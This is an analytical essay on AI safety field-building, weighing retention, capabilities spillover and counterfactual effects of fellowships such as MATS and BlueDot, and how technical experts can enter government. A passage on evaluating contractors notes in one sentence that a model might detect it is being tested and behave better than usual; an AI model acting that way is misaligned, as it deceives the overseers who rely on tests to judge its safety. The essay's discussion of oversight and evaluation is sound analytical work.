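The existing figures are snapshots of people who trained at different times, which can hide a steady loss. Suppose that 80% of one programme's fellows enter safety work and none ever leave. A survey of those who finished one, two and three years ago would find 80% of each group in the field. Now suppose that 90% of another programme's fellows enter, but 5% of those who remain leave every year. The shares would be about 86%, 81% and 77%, an average of about 81%, so the two programmes' averages would be nearly identical. After ten years, though, 80% of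 the first programme's fellows would still be in the field, compared with 54% of the second's.

Rapid growth makes the problem worse because recent fellows, who have had the least time to leave, make up a larger share of the total when each cohort is bigger than the last. Late arrivals have the opposite effect, since someone who finishes a PhD first may take a safety job three years after their fellowship.

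BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* comes closest to a long-term follow-up. When BlueDot surveyed graduates of its 2022 course in 2024, it counted 123 working roughly full time on AI safety, up from 18 when the course began. That is 37% of the cohort, compared with 14% for all of BlueDot's courses, perhaps because the 2022 graduates had longer to find jobs or because people who studied AI safety in 2022 were unusually committed.

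This is encouraging evidence that people keep entering the field well after a course ends, but it doesn't measure retention, because the totals would look the same if some of the original 18 had left and others had taken their place. To measure retention, a programme would need to record what each person was doing one, two and three years after finishing, including the people who had stopped replying to emails. Public profiles would cover most of them.

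### Does training feed capabilities work?

Much of what fellowships and bootcamps teach is equally useful for making AI more powerful. ARENA's participants learn to build language models and train them with reinforcement learning, skills that any AI company would want. ARENA tries to limit the risk that participants will use these skills to make AI more powerful by selecting people who seem likely to choose safety work and by advertising mainly where people already know something about the subject.

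Few trained people are known to go into capabilities work, but the exact share is uncertain. In its 2024 survey, MATS first reported that 7% of respondents worked on capabilities, then corrected this to 1.4%, or one person. Two more people gave the same answer after the analysis cut-off. Including them would raise the figure to three out of 74, or 4.1%, though MATS considers it unfair to count them and not the other late replies.

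MATS published their job descriptions, which show how blurred the category is. Two of the three worked at Anthropic, at least one of them on pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Pretraining is clearly capabilities work, but the third person was involved with "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator, which many people would count as safety work.

Clay estimated that 4.5% of the fellows in his data, about 30 people, worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams. He excluded only people who were explicitly on a safety team, so the 30 may include people who work on policy or security, or whose profiles don't name their team. But his estimate doesn't cover capabilities work at smaller companies.

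A MATS staff member has given a less flattering figure, saying that the program's career records show eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job. If those eight correspond to the 80% of alumni in safety work, then about 10% work on capabilities, or about 45 of the 446 people trained by January 2026. This is probably the most realistic of the three estimates, because MATS has no reason to exaggerate how many alumni work on capabilities, and its records presumably include people who ignored the survey.

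### Can a few capabilities hires cancel out the benefit?

One defence of MATS relies on the relative sizes of the capabilities and safety fields. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a ratio of ten to one. If MATS sent 500 people into each field, which is a pessimistic assumption, there would be 10,500 capabilities researchers and 1,500 safety researchers, a ratio of seven to one. The balance would shift towards safety even though half of the fellows went into capabilities research.

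The arithmetic is right, but lowering the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers is valuable only if that ratio determines the danger. Starting from ten to one, an extra safety researcher lowers the ratio by about 0.01, while an extra capabilities researcher raises it by 0.001. Anyone who uses this measure therefore assumes that a safety hire does about ten times as much good as a capabilities hire does harm. On the same measure, a programme that sent 900 people into capabilities and 100 into safety would count as making the world safer, since the ratio would fall to 9.9.

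It is better to make the assumption explicit. Let *b* be the good that an average safety hire does and *d* the harm that an average capabilities hire does. The overall effect of sending 500 people into each is

500 × *b* − 500 × *d*,

which is negative whenever *d* is greater than *b*. If one capabilities researcher speeds up dangerous AI by more than one safety researcher makes it safer, the imaginary programme does harm, whatever happens to the ratio.

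The real figures are far more favourable. With eight safety hires for every capabilities hire, the overall effect is positive as long as *d* is less than eight times *b*. The MATS staff member who gave the eight-to-one figure thinks about 100 capabilities researchers would cancel out one new safety researcher, though they also consider ten a reasonable guess. Nobody has measured *d* or *b*. But frontier AI companies have thousands of applicants and can usually replace one with another who is nearly as good, which suggests that an average capabilities hire makes little difference.

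The average could be misleading if a few people have very large effects. One former fellow who discovers a much more efficient way to train models might outweigh the work of dozens of ordinary safety researchers. The harm also depends on what people would have done otherwise, since a programme isn't responsible for someone who was always going to join a pretraining team. Some people think it is useful to have capabilities staff who understand the risks, because they may take warnings more seriously or later move into safety work. Others worry that these staff will use what they learned about safety to build powerful systems faster.

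### When safety research makes AI more powerful

Safety researchers may also advance capabilities themselves, which a count of job titles would miss. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work". His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method to get models to do what people want, but it also made chatbots far more useful and helped set off the commercial boom that followed ChatGPT.

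Kidd thinks others would soon have invented the method anyway, and that a delay of a year or two would have achieved little because so few people were working on safety at the time. This is plausible, since the basic idea was already circulating. But the boom drew enormous sums into AI, and a slower start might have given governments more time to prepare. Kidd is undecided about whether the method sped up AI more than necessary.

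Some critics have a more troubling worry, that researchers may learn to make today's models reliable enough to sell without learning how to control systems much smarter than people. Companies would then deploy each new model with more confidence and move on to the next, until they built one on which the methods failed. If so, some safety hires also do harm, and *b* in the formula could be negative for them. The worry applies more to work that makes products behave better than to tests that reveal dangerous abilities or to research on enforcing international agreements. A programme's effect therefore depends on what its fellows research as well as on who employs them.

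### Did field-building help create the AI companies?

The most serious criticism of field-building concerns its role in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. People who worried early about catastrophic risks from AI helped to create the circles from which these companies emerged, so their founding was a result of field-building, defined broadly. One critic argues that if the companies count, field-building has probably done far more harm than good so far, because they have led the race to build more powerful AI.

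Asya Bergal, who works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, replies that anyone who blames field-building for the companies should also credit it with the wider movement to prevent AI catastrophes. She thinks the world would be worse off overall without that movement. Powerful AI might have arrived somewhat later, but she doubts the delay would have been long enough to help much, and she thinks people would have faced the risks with less understanding and less useful preparation. She also expects field-building to speed up AI much less in future, because so much money and talent now flows into AI for other reasons.

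Bergal helps to fund this work, so she isn't neutral. She is right that a fair account must include the benefits as well as the harms, but that doesn't tell us which are greater. Nobody can observe how AI would have developed if the people who worried about it early on had kept quiet, and other companies might have built similar systems a few years later.

Her argument about the future is much stronger. When only a few small groups were trying to build general AI, one more founder or investor could change the industry's course. Today even a large fellowship adds only a handful of people to companies that employ thousands, but the same number of recruits noticeably enlarges a small safety organisation.

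Another participant in this debate agrees that the benefits should be counted, but thinks some field-building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad. They judge a programme roughly by where its graduates end up. They object to programmes that mainly send people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, and favour those that put people in jobs where they help others understand what is happening. By that standard, even a safety job at a frontier AI company could count against a programme. Many fellows and mentors would disagree, because some safety research needs access to the most capable models. Both sides would have better evidence if programmes published how many fellows join each company and which teams they work on.

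## How much difference do the programmes make, and at what cost?

Even if 80% of a programme's fellows go on to work in AI safety, some of them would have done so anyway. Suppose *N* people take part, a share *a* of them enter the field, and a share *b* would have entered without the programme. Then

extra careers = *N* × (*a* − *b*)

cost per extra career = budget ÷ extra careers.

A hypothetical fellowship spends $6 million on 100 fellows, 80 of whom enter the field. Its budget of $60,000 per fellow is plausible, because MATS's stipend and computing allowance come to $43,200 for each winter 2027 fellow, before housing, meals and staff.

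| Share who would have entered anyway | Extra careers | Cost per extra career |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | $75,000 |
| 20% | 60 | $100,000 |
| 40% | 40 | $150,000 |
| 60% | 20 | $300,000 |
| 70% | 10 | $600,000 |
| 78% | 2 | $3 million |

The cost per additional career rises slowly at first, then extremely fast, as the share of participants who would have entered the field anyway grows. This is a problem for selective programmes, because the people they choose are the most likely to have entered without help. A bootcamp that raises the share of its participants who enter the field from 5% to 20% adds 15 careers per 100 people. The hypothetical fellowship places 80% of its fellows, but if 70% would have entered anyway, it adds only 10 per 100.

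Programmes know *a* roughly, but hardly any have tried to measure *b*. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 of them, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot and Anthropic Fellows. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. Those that mentioned what would have happened without the programme had only asked their participants.

Counting extra careers also leaves out how much sooner people start. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to the audit that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety as fast as possible, whether or not they would have arrived eventually. Suppose 60 of the 100 imaginary fellows would have entered anyway, but a year later. Over ten years, the 20 extra careers add 200 years of work and the earlier starts add 60. If only the next three years matter, they each add 60. Kidd's defence is therefore good if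 you expect transformative AI very soon, and much weaker otherwise.

A further problem is that someone equally good might have filled the post anyway, in which case, Thomas-Walters argues, the placement adds nothing to the field. When dozens of capable juniors want the same research job, a fellowship that gets its own graduate hired has mostly changed who got it. Filling a head of operations post that would have stayed empty is a real gain. Programmes could find out which case is more common by asking employers who else was in the final round, and what they would have done if the graduate hadn't applied. Even if an employer would have hired the next candidate, the fellowship may have saved it weeks of screening.

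### What people in the field say influenced them

The best-known evidence that field-building works comes from Coefficient Giving's 2020 and 2023 surveys, which asked people working, or likely to work, on catastrophic risks what had shaped their careers. In one section, respondents listed the four most important influences without prompting, and could name anything, including a partner. According to Asya Bergal, 60% of the 2023 respondents named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding.

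| Influence named in the top four, 2023 | Respondents (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AI Safety Fundamentals online course | 5 | 2% |

These answers support the multiplier argument's premise that deliberate effort can change people's careers, but they are much less useful for estimating the size of the effect.

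The surveys start with people who succeeded and work backwards. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, a write-up of the 2020 survey, Rose describes it as "primarily data about success stories". The results would be the same whether the 82 people who credited a university group came from groups that reached 1,000 students or 20,000. Estimating *a* and *b* requires starting with all participants, including those who lost interest after two meetings.

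According to Rose's account of the survey's methods, the funder and its advisers also invited only people whose careers they considered especially promising to take the 2020 survey, and some of the advisers worked at organisations it asked about. Respondents received $200 for a survey that probably took about three hours. Non-response is a minor worry, since 217 of the 242 people invited replied. A bigger worry is that a major funder was asking about its own grants, and many respondents presumably worked for organisations it supported or might want its money later.

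People may also name influences that were not necessary. Someone who lists a student group, a conference, 80,000 Hours and a book might have needed only one of them, yet all four get the credit. Julian Hazell, who works on AI policy at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that a career grant and the GovAI fellowship were very important to him, but that he would probably have found his way into AI governance regardless, only more slowly. A top-four list of influences would not distinguish him from someone who would otherwise have chosen an unrelated career.

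The 2020 respondents had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas in 2015, on average, and Rose thinks such people typically took two to four years to become visible to the advisers. MATS was less than two years old at the start of 2023, so its 2% mostly reflects how new it was. People may also be more likely to credit whatever first got them interested than the training that later made them employable.

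The surveys are probably more useful for comparing kinds of field-building, since some of these biases affect every kind. Rose had thought it plausible that a few efforts would be more than 100 times as influential as the rest, but the credit was spread much more evenly. On one measure from 2020, organisations got about 40% of the credit, conversations with particular people 30%, books and other writing 15%, and groups and discussion forums 10%. The effective altruism groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard got 40% to 55% of the credit given to all such groups. Those four groups may have been unusually good, or their universities may admit people who were likely to do well anyway.

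### What participants think would have happened

MATS asked its early alumni more directly. In the 2024 survey, to which 46% replied, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This is weaker evidence of impact than it sounds, because "possibly" can mean only a slight chance, and MATS combined the two answers, so we can't tell how many people chose "probably". The most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum. The question was also about publications, so the answers don't show whether alumni would have entered the field without MATS.

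Claims about speed were more modest. About 10% said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Only 8% thought MATS had made the work much better.

Critics have seized on the same survey's finding that some 30% of respondents would have come without a stipend. Thomas-Walters considers this possibly the most significant result in the MATS report, because people keen enough to work unpaid are also the most likely to have found another route. She may be right about their motivation, but people will also give up three months' pay for something that makes a big difference to them, and their willingness to come for free doesn't show that they would have found a mentor elsewhere. The figure is better evidence that MATS could pay some fellows less than that the programme makes no difference.

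A few alumni thought MATS had set them back in some way. One thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job, and another had strained relations with a PhD supervisor. A third said they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS and was less than 70% sure that this was a good thing. Surveys of alumni can pick up these drawbacks, but they can't show what happened to the people MATS turned down.

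The 26 people who finished ARENA's summer 2026 bootcamp estimated that learning the material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks on average, compared with five on the course. If these estimates are right, the course saved them about 120 weeks of study in total, or a little over two working years. But one participant told ARENA that the main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", rather than speed. If many participants would have given up partway through studying alone, the true saving is larger than 4.6 weeks each, but people are poor judges of whether they would have given up.

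ARENA's staff have also looked at what happened to applicants near the borderline for admission. They say attending made a difference, but they haven't published the comparison, and they concede that the benefit could come from having ARENA on a CV rather than from anything learned there.

### Skills or connections?

A programme's impact depends a good deal on whether it improves people's research skills, which adds to what the field can do, or merely gives them a credential. A credential mostly helps one applicant beat another, though it also helps employers assess people they don't know.

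In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, respondents said how the programme had helped them:

| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| Stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

According to the summary beside these figures, connections and CVs "dominate the list" and alumni named skills less often, but MATS's own table puts skills first. The summary could be defended by adding together the mentions of CVs, connections and references, which come to 75. However, one person could give several answers, so that total doesn't show that more people valued those things than valued skills. The 2024 survey also points towards skills. When MATS asked how the programme had helped alumni get through hiring rounds, 49% mentioned skills and 38% mentioned credentials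 that employers could recognise.

Neither survey can show that alumni learned more than they would have in a job, but both suggest that MATS provides more than an expensive credential.

In 2024, 82% of the alumni said their peers were the most valuable part or a significant part of what they gained from the programme, compared with 72% for mentorship. Mentors are a fellowship's scarcest resource, while bringing peers together costs relatively little. An office with desks, lunches and a small computing budget might therefore provide much of the benefit at a fraction of the cost. But it might fail badly if the peers are valuable only because mentors chose them.

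### Did BlueDot create 100 careers?

80,000 Hours credits BlueDot with the equivalent of nearly 100 careers by assuming that its courses made each of nearly 1,000 alumni in the field about 10% more likely to join. The formula above helps check whether this is reasonable. BlueDot had reached about 7,000 people, so *a* is roughly 14.3%, and *b* must be 12.9% for the courses to have added 100 careers. This would mean the courses raised the share of participants entering AI safety by 1.4 percentage points.

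That is a small effect, and in one respect the estimate looks cautious. The number of graduates of BlueDot's 2022 course working full time on AI safety rose by 105 in about two years. If the course caused even half of that rise, this cohort alone would account for more than 50 of the 100 careers.

But AI safety was growing quickly at the time, and people who signed up for a course on it in 2022 were people one would expect to join the field anyway. The total also looks odd, because nearly 1,000 BlueDot alumni in full-time AI safety jobs would almost equal the 1,100 full-time staff at all known AI safety organisations in September 2025. BlueDot probably counts jobs that the headcount missed, or the field may have grown a lot since. Either way, taking a BlueDot course seems to have become normal for newcomers, and the more common it is, the less we learn from finding that someone in the field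 has taken one.

80,000 Hours acknowledges that a full estimate would include alumni who take jobs later, subtract those who leave and give some credit to people outside BlueDot's staff, such as its course facilitators. Those corrections partly cancel out, and they affect the estimate far less than the assumed 10% does.

A rough upper limit on the cost is easier to estimate. BlueDot has raised $35 million, according to Thomas-Walters. If it had spent all of this to produce 100 extra careers, each would have cost $350,000. It has presumably spent much less so far, which would make the cost per career lower. If the true effect were 1% instead of 10%, the limit would be $3.5 million per career. The number of extra careers could plausibly be 20, 100 or 300, and a funder would make very different decisions depending on which was right.

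### Attempts to put a price on impact

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, commissioned the most elaborate published attempt to compare programmes, a set of cost-effectiveness models. The models measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One unit is a year's work by an average machine-learning research scientist on a topic about as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist deliberate attempts to fool them). Work on a more relevant topic counts for more. A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of one.

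For each participant, the model multiplies together the chance of becoming a researcher, the person's ability, the relevance of the research, their productivity and the chance that they stay in AI. It adds up the results over a career, giving less weight to later years, then subtracts the total calculated in the same way for a world without the programme.

Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* starts with a toy case. A $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and working for 58 years. With the programme they would study something relevant to safety, and without it something irrelevant. The benefit is

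10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 research years, or 58 for every $1 million.

The example also shows the model's main weakness. The programme has a large effect because the modellers assumed that nobody would do relevant research without it. In the real models, they used less extreme guesses, but they still assumed a value for *b* rather than measuring it.

| Programme | Cost | Extra research years | Per $1 million |
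|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for school pupils | $9m | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Paying a talented scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Workshop at the NeurIPS conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

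The last line implies that a party can produce a year of safety research for about $35, which is probably far too low. If it were accurate, the field should have moved nearly all its funding to parties. The figure more likely comes from multiplying small guesses about how many guests changed their research plans, and by how much.

The estimates for students also vary widely. Undergraduate stipends came out at 560 research years per $1 million in a simple version of the model. The figure rose to 2,600 and then 18,000 with adjustments for ability and relevance, but fell to 340 once the modellers allowed for productivity, people leaving and the lower value of later research. They valued research 20% less for each year it was delayed, so work done in eight years' time was worth about a sixth as much as work done immediately. Someone who thought research would become 20% more valuable each year,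 because better models would exist to study, would value that later work about 26 times as highly as the modellers did.

The Center for AI Safety openly described many of the inputs as guesses made after "a short moment of thought", and said it hadn't discussed the Atlas figures with the fellowship's main organisers. It also gave a poor score to its own summer course, which it had discontinued. The absolute numbers mostly reflect what a few people believed in 2023, but the rankings among student programmes may still be of some use, since cheap programmes that involve PhD students did well for understandable reasons.

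For its *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024), commissioned by the camp's organisers, the research consultancy Arb Research looked up 101 participants in three remote camps. Twenty-one had published on AI or AI safety since the camp but not before. Arb then removed those who already had research experience in a related field, which left eight people (7.9%) who had plausibly changed direction. It estimated that 5% to 10% of participants became safety researchers because of the camp.

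The programmes cost $60,000 to $300,000 for every 100 participants, or between $6,000 and $60,000 per new researcher, with a middle range of $12,000 to $30,000. That middle range is well below the cost of individual retraining grants. Arb found that the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, paid an average of $53,000 to support one person for a year of retraining.

However, Arb's estimate of *b* is also indirect. People who first publish after a camp might have done so anyway, because those who sign up for a research project are already thinking about research. Only four of the 24 former participants who replied to Arb's survey called the camp pivotal. If the camp changed nobody else's direction, the rate would be 4 out of 249, or 1.6%, and a new researcher would cost $37,500 to $188,000. Arb's directors are also camp alumni, and the assessment cites one of them as a typical example of a researcher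 the camp produced. The author who did the analysis worked independently, but invited the directors and the camp's organisers to comment before publication.

AI Safety Camp was one of the poorest programmes in the audit, but the only one to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Kidd says it did so because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to pay for such a study. He also says that Coefficient Giving has carried out several detailed investigations of MATS and kept them private. The findings may reassure Coefficient Giving, but other donors and applicants deciding whether to leave a job can't see them.

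ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, responded to the audit by publishing an assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. It includes the survey's response rate and the full cost per outcome, but no comparison group. ML4Good's staff say they will try to add one for their next cohort.

### What science funders have learned

Other fields have measured this kind of effect with much better methods, such as the regression discontinuity design. Suppose reviewers score applicants out of 100 and a funder pays for everyone above 80. Applicants who scored 79 and 81 are practically the same, but only those who scored 81 get the money. If career outcomes are sharply better just above 80, the award is the likely cause.

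In *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) studied everyone who applied for a postdoctoral training grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000. Winning a grant led to about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%.

*The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2018) is more relevant here because it covers careers. According to NBER's *Postdoctoral Fellowships and Career Choice in Science* (2018), the study followed 14,276 applicants for NIH fellowships and compared winners with unsuccessful applicants who had very similar characteristics. A fellowship raised the chance of later NIH research funding by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points, and the chance of winning the standard grant for an independent researcher by 4.6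 to 6.1 points.

These effects are real and come from a well-established programme, but they are far smaller than the 80-point effect implied by comparing an 80% placement rate with zero. If the imaginary $6 million fellowship had an effect of 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points, it would add six to eight careers at about $730,000 to $950,000 each. AI safety fellowships could well have a larger effect, because NIH applicants already had PhDs and were on a clear path into research, while a software engineer who wants to study AI control has fewer ways in. But anyone who thinks the effect is 40 or 50 points would need a reason why it is so much larger than in biomedicine.

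Some awards seem to have no measurable effect. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compared Russian medical researchers who won grants with those who were turned down. The winners' publications, citations and doctorates didn't increase more than those of the rejected applicants. Combining the results with similar studies from four other countries produced a small positive effect, but the author attributed this to winners who were already publishing quickly before the award and continued to do so. A comparison of MATS fellows with everyone MATS rejects would have the same problem.

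A small programme can do a useful study of its effects. *Mentored training and its association with dissemination and implementation research output* evaluated an American course for early-career cancer researchers by comparing 55 fellows with 47 unsuccessful applicants. The researchers used public records of papers and grants, so they didn't need a survey, and they removed identifying details before classifying the work. The numbers are similar to the size of one MATS cohort from a few years ago.

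### A comparison that fellowships could make

MATS can't simply copy the NIH studies, because no single score decides who gets in. But it could compare the 126 people who received offers for summer 2026 with the 63 on the waiting list, by checking who in each group was working full time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. This would be cheap and wouldn't require any change to the programme.

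The researchers should compare everyone who received an offer, including those who declined it, with everyone who didn't, because people who decline may have better options. They should publish their definition of success before looking at any results. Whoever classifies the jobs shouldn't know which people got in. Using old applications would require fresh consent or a documented legal justification, since applicants didn't submit them for research.

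This comparison would probably overstate MATS's effect a little, since mentors preferred the people at the top of their lists. Thomas-Walters cites one senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers, made early on and again later. The ratings hardly changed on average, but individual scores typically moved by more than a point out of ten, and the two who did best had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". If experts are this uncertain, the last person admitted and the first person turned away could easily have been ranked the other way round, so the bias may be small.

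Some people on the MATS waiting list will join Astra, Pivotal or another fellowship. Comparing MATS fellows with the waiting list would then show how much MATS adds over the next-best option, which is what a funder choosing between programmes wants to know. But it would understate what fellowships achieve as a group.

A lottery would remove the bias. Each mentor could choose most of their fellows as usual, then name two people they would be equally happy to have in the last place and let MATS draw lots. Kidd's objections to randomising are that mentors are volunteers who want the best people, that every cohort counts when time is short, and that the most important results take six to 18 months to appear. Those are good reasons not to randomise a whole cohort, but they are much weaker against a draw between two people the mentor rates equally. MATS would need to tell applicants about the draw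 in advance, and some would find it fairer than being told they had narrowly lost on merit.

Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that helps people find work improving animal welfare, randomly selected 68 of 134 applicants to be offered a careers call and 161 of 321 to be offered a place on an online course. After six months, the people offered help reported more changes to their plans or behaviour than the control groups did. But more people in the control groups failed to answer the final survey, and a reanalysis found no statistically significant differences. The charity also checked LinkedIn, which doesn't require people to reply. A fellowship running a similar trial should make LinkedIn data its main measure from the start.

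The remaining difficulty is numbers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²

people. Detecting a rise from 40% to 60% takes about 95 in each group. A rise from 40% to 50% takes 385, and an effect of six points, similar to the NIH fellowships', takes more than 1,000.

Comparing MATS's 126 offers with its 63 waiting-list places would give about the same statistical power as comparing two groups of 84. One cohort could be enough to detect an effect of about 21 percentage points, and three similar cohorts, a year's worth at the current pace, an effect of about 12. A lottery for 30 places a cohort would need just over three cohorts to detect an effect of 20 points. LASR Labs, with 12 to 16 fellows, would have to pool its data with other programmes, which would show whether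 such fellowships work in general but not whether LASR does. If a small study found no clear difference, that would not mean the programme had failed. The result should be reported as a range of possible effects, perhaps from slightly harmful to very good.

Even a perfect lottery would measure the effect only on borderline applicants. An ML4Good staff member says that their bootcamps mostly exist for the best three participants out of 15, who may well achieve more than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters responds that the best participants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points are reasonable, but Marius Hobbhahn's case shows why neither settles the matter. He was already doing safety research on a grant before he joined MATS in 2023, so MATS did not bring him into the field. But he went on to found Apollo Research, which he says would not exist without MATS, and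 a count of people entering the field would miss that.

Funders could still use a study of borderline applicants to decide whether to pay for 120 places or 100, which is the decision they face most years. Coefficient Giving has said it is considering a project to set clearer standards for how grantees track their results. It funds MATS, BlueDot and many of the other programmes, so it could ask each of them to list the applicants it narrowly rejected and check what they are doing 18 months later.

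## How can outside experts come to work for a government?

Governments need technical AI staff to test models, investigate incidents, write standards, advise ministers and check companies' claims about their products. This work grew quickly in 2026. In June, the White House told federal agencies to ask leading developers to submit their most capable models for cybersecurity tests before release, according to ARY News' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position*. Developers can refuse, but if they agree, the government needs people who can run the tests.

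Another case that month shows why governments need technical staff for incidents too. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes how the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials believed they had learned of a way around the models' safeguards, reportedly after Amazon's chief executive warned the White House. Anthropic then disabled both models for every customer. Before giving such an order, a government has to decide whether a reported bypass is a serious danger or a routine flaw. To avoid relying on a company's word, it needs officials who have broken safeguards before and can test the method themselves.

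Writing standards requires similar knowledge. A rule that companies must test for dangerous abilities means little until someone specifies the test, the number of attempts and what counts as failing. Politicians need even more basic help. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-of-centre think tank, says in Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* that congressional staff come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction.

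### Why not buy the work in?

A government could pay a contractor to do most of this, but judging a test takes much the same knowledge as running one. Suppose a contractor tries 200 times to get a model to help design a pathogen, fails every time and reports that the model is safe. An official with no experience of testing might accept that. An experienced one would first work out what 200 failures can show. If the model has a chance *p* of helping on each attempt, the chance of 200 failures in a row is

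(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰.

This is about 5% when *p* is 1.5%, so the result can't rule out a success rate of 1.5%. At that rate, 10,000 attempts by determined users would produce 150 successes. The experienced official would also ask whether the contractor had removed the model's safeguards, how skilled the testers were, and whether the model might have detected that it was being tested and behaved better than usual.

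A government without experts on staff struggles to write the contract and to tell which bidder is competent. *Governing by Assignment* (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a legal study of temporary postings to US agencies, suggests borrowing academics to help supervise contractors. This work suits a part-time expert because checking a test plan takes far less time than carrying it out.

The US Congress once had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and abolished in the 1990s. The office produced about 750 reports over 23 years. It cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. Legislators who can't get a technical briefing from their own staff can easily get one from a company. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google together spent $48.5 million on lobbying in 2025, according to Transformer, although Meta and Google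 lobby on much besides AI.

In-house experts are not enough either, because politicians can pressure them. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, covers the American testing centre CAISI, which the government renamed CAISSI that autumn. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The centre had also stopped publishing its research. Critics worry that the White House could soften findings to please the industry, while others think closer ties could bring the centre more money and attention. Either way, an outside evaluator who can publish would make bad results harder to hide.

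AI companies choose and pay their outside evaluators, so an evaluator who wants to work for a company again has a reason to be lenient. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit evaluators, collect fees from AI companies and decide which evaluator tests which company. This would remove much of the incentive to please the client. But paying the fee would be voluntary, so a company that expected an embarrassing result could stay out.

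Governments should therefore want both kinds of expert. In *CAISI Letter*, US Senator Budd (2026) likewise argued to the administration that the country needs public and private capacity to evaluate frontier AI.

### Seven routes into government

**A permanent post** is the obvious route but usually the slowest. The government hires someone under ordinary civil service law and pays their whole salary for as long as they want to stay. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Permanent staff can follow a company's models over several years and learn which officials need to hear about a problem. But their technical knowledge may go out of date, and few governments can match what AI companies pay, so the UK exempted its AI Security Institute from the usual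 pay limits.

**A fixed-term post** suits researchers who don't want to leave research for good. The agency pays their salary, and both sides know when the job will end. Partnership for Public Service's *The Benefits, Challenges and Potential of Federal Public-Private Talent Exchanges* explains that US rules allow temporary appointments of up to a year and term appointments of one to four years. The EU AI Office hires many of its technology specialists as contract staff. Someone from Anthropic or OpenAI can take such a post after resigning.

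**A secondment** lets an expert work for a government without resigning from their current job. The main American law on secondments is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, guidance from the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM), explains how it works. A federal agency signs a written agreement with a university, nonprofit, or state or local government, and doesn't need OPM's approval. The posting can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it for two more. The agency can pay all, some or none of the cost, though OPM advises that the side that benefits more should pay the larger share.

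Private companies can't lend staff under this law, so a researcher at OpenAI isn't eligible, but one at a nonprofit such as METR might be. The nonprofit may first have to qualify under the regulations on eCFR, the government's online rulebook, which cover organisations whose main functions include advice, research or training for governments, or for universities concerned with public management. The researcher must also have held a career position at the nonprofit for at least 90 days. At the agency, they can lead a project and assign work, but they can't do other parts of a manager's job, such as rating staff.

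Secondments are little known but fairly common. In 2022, people on secondment filled nearly one in eight full-time positions at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American research. President Biden's National AI Director was also on secondment. The Government Accountability Office found in 2022 that the Office of Personnel Management lacks the data to track secondments, so the total is unknown. Cui and colleagues consider secondments a quick and fairly cheap way to get expertise, but acknowledge that secondments can't fix the government's wider shortage of staff.

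OPM also tells agencies not to offer secondees permanent jobs or use the scheme to help people change careers. These rules suit an agency that wants to borrow a professor for a year, but they are a poor fit for field-builders, who generally hope the people they place will stay.

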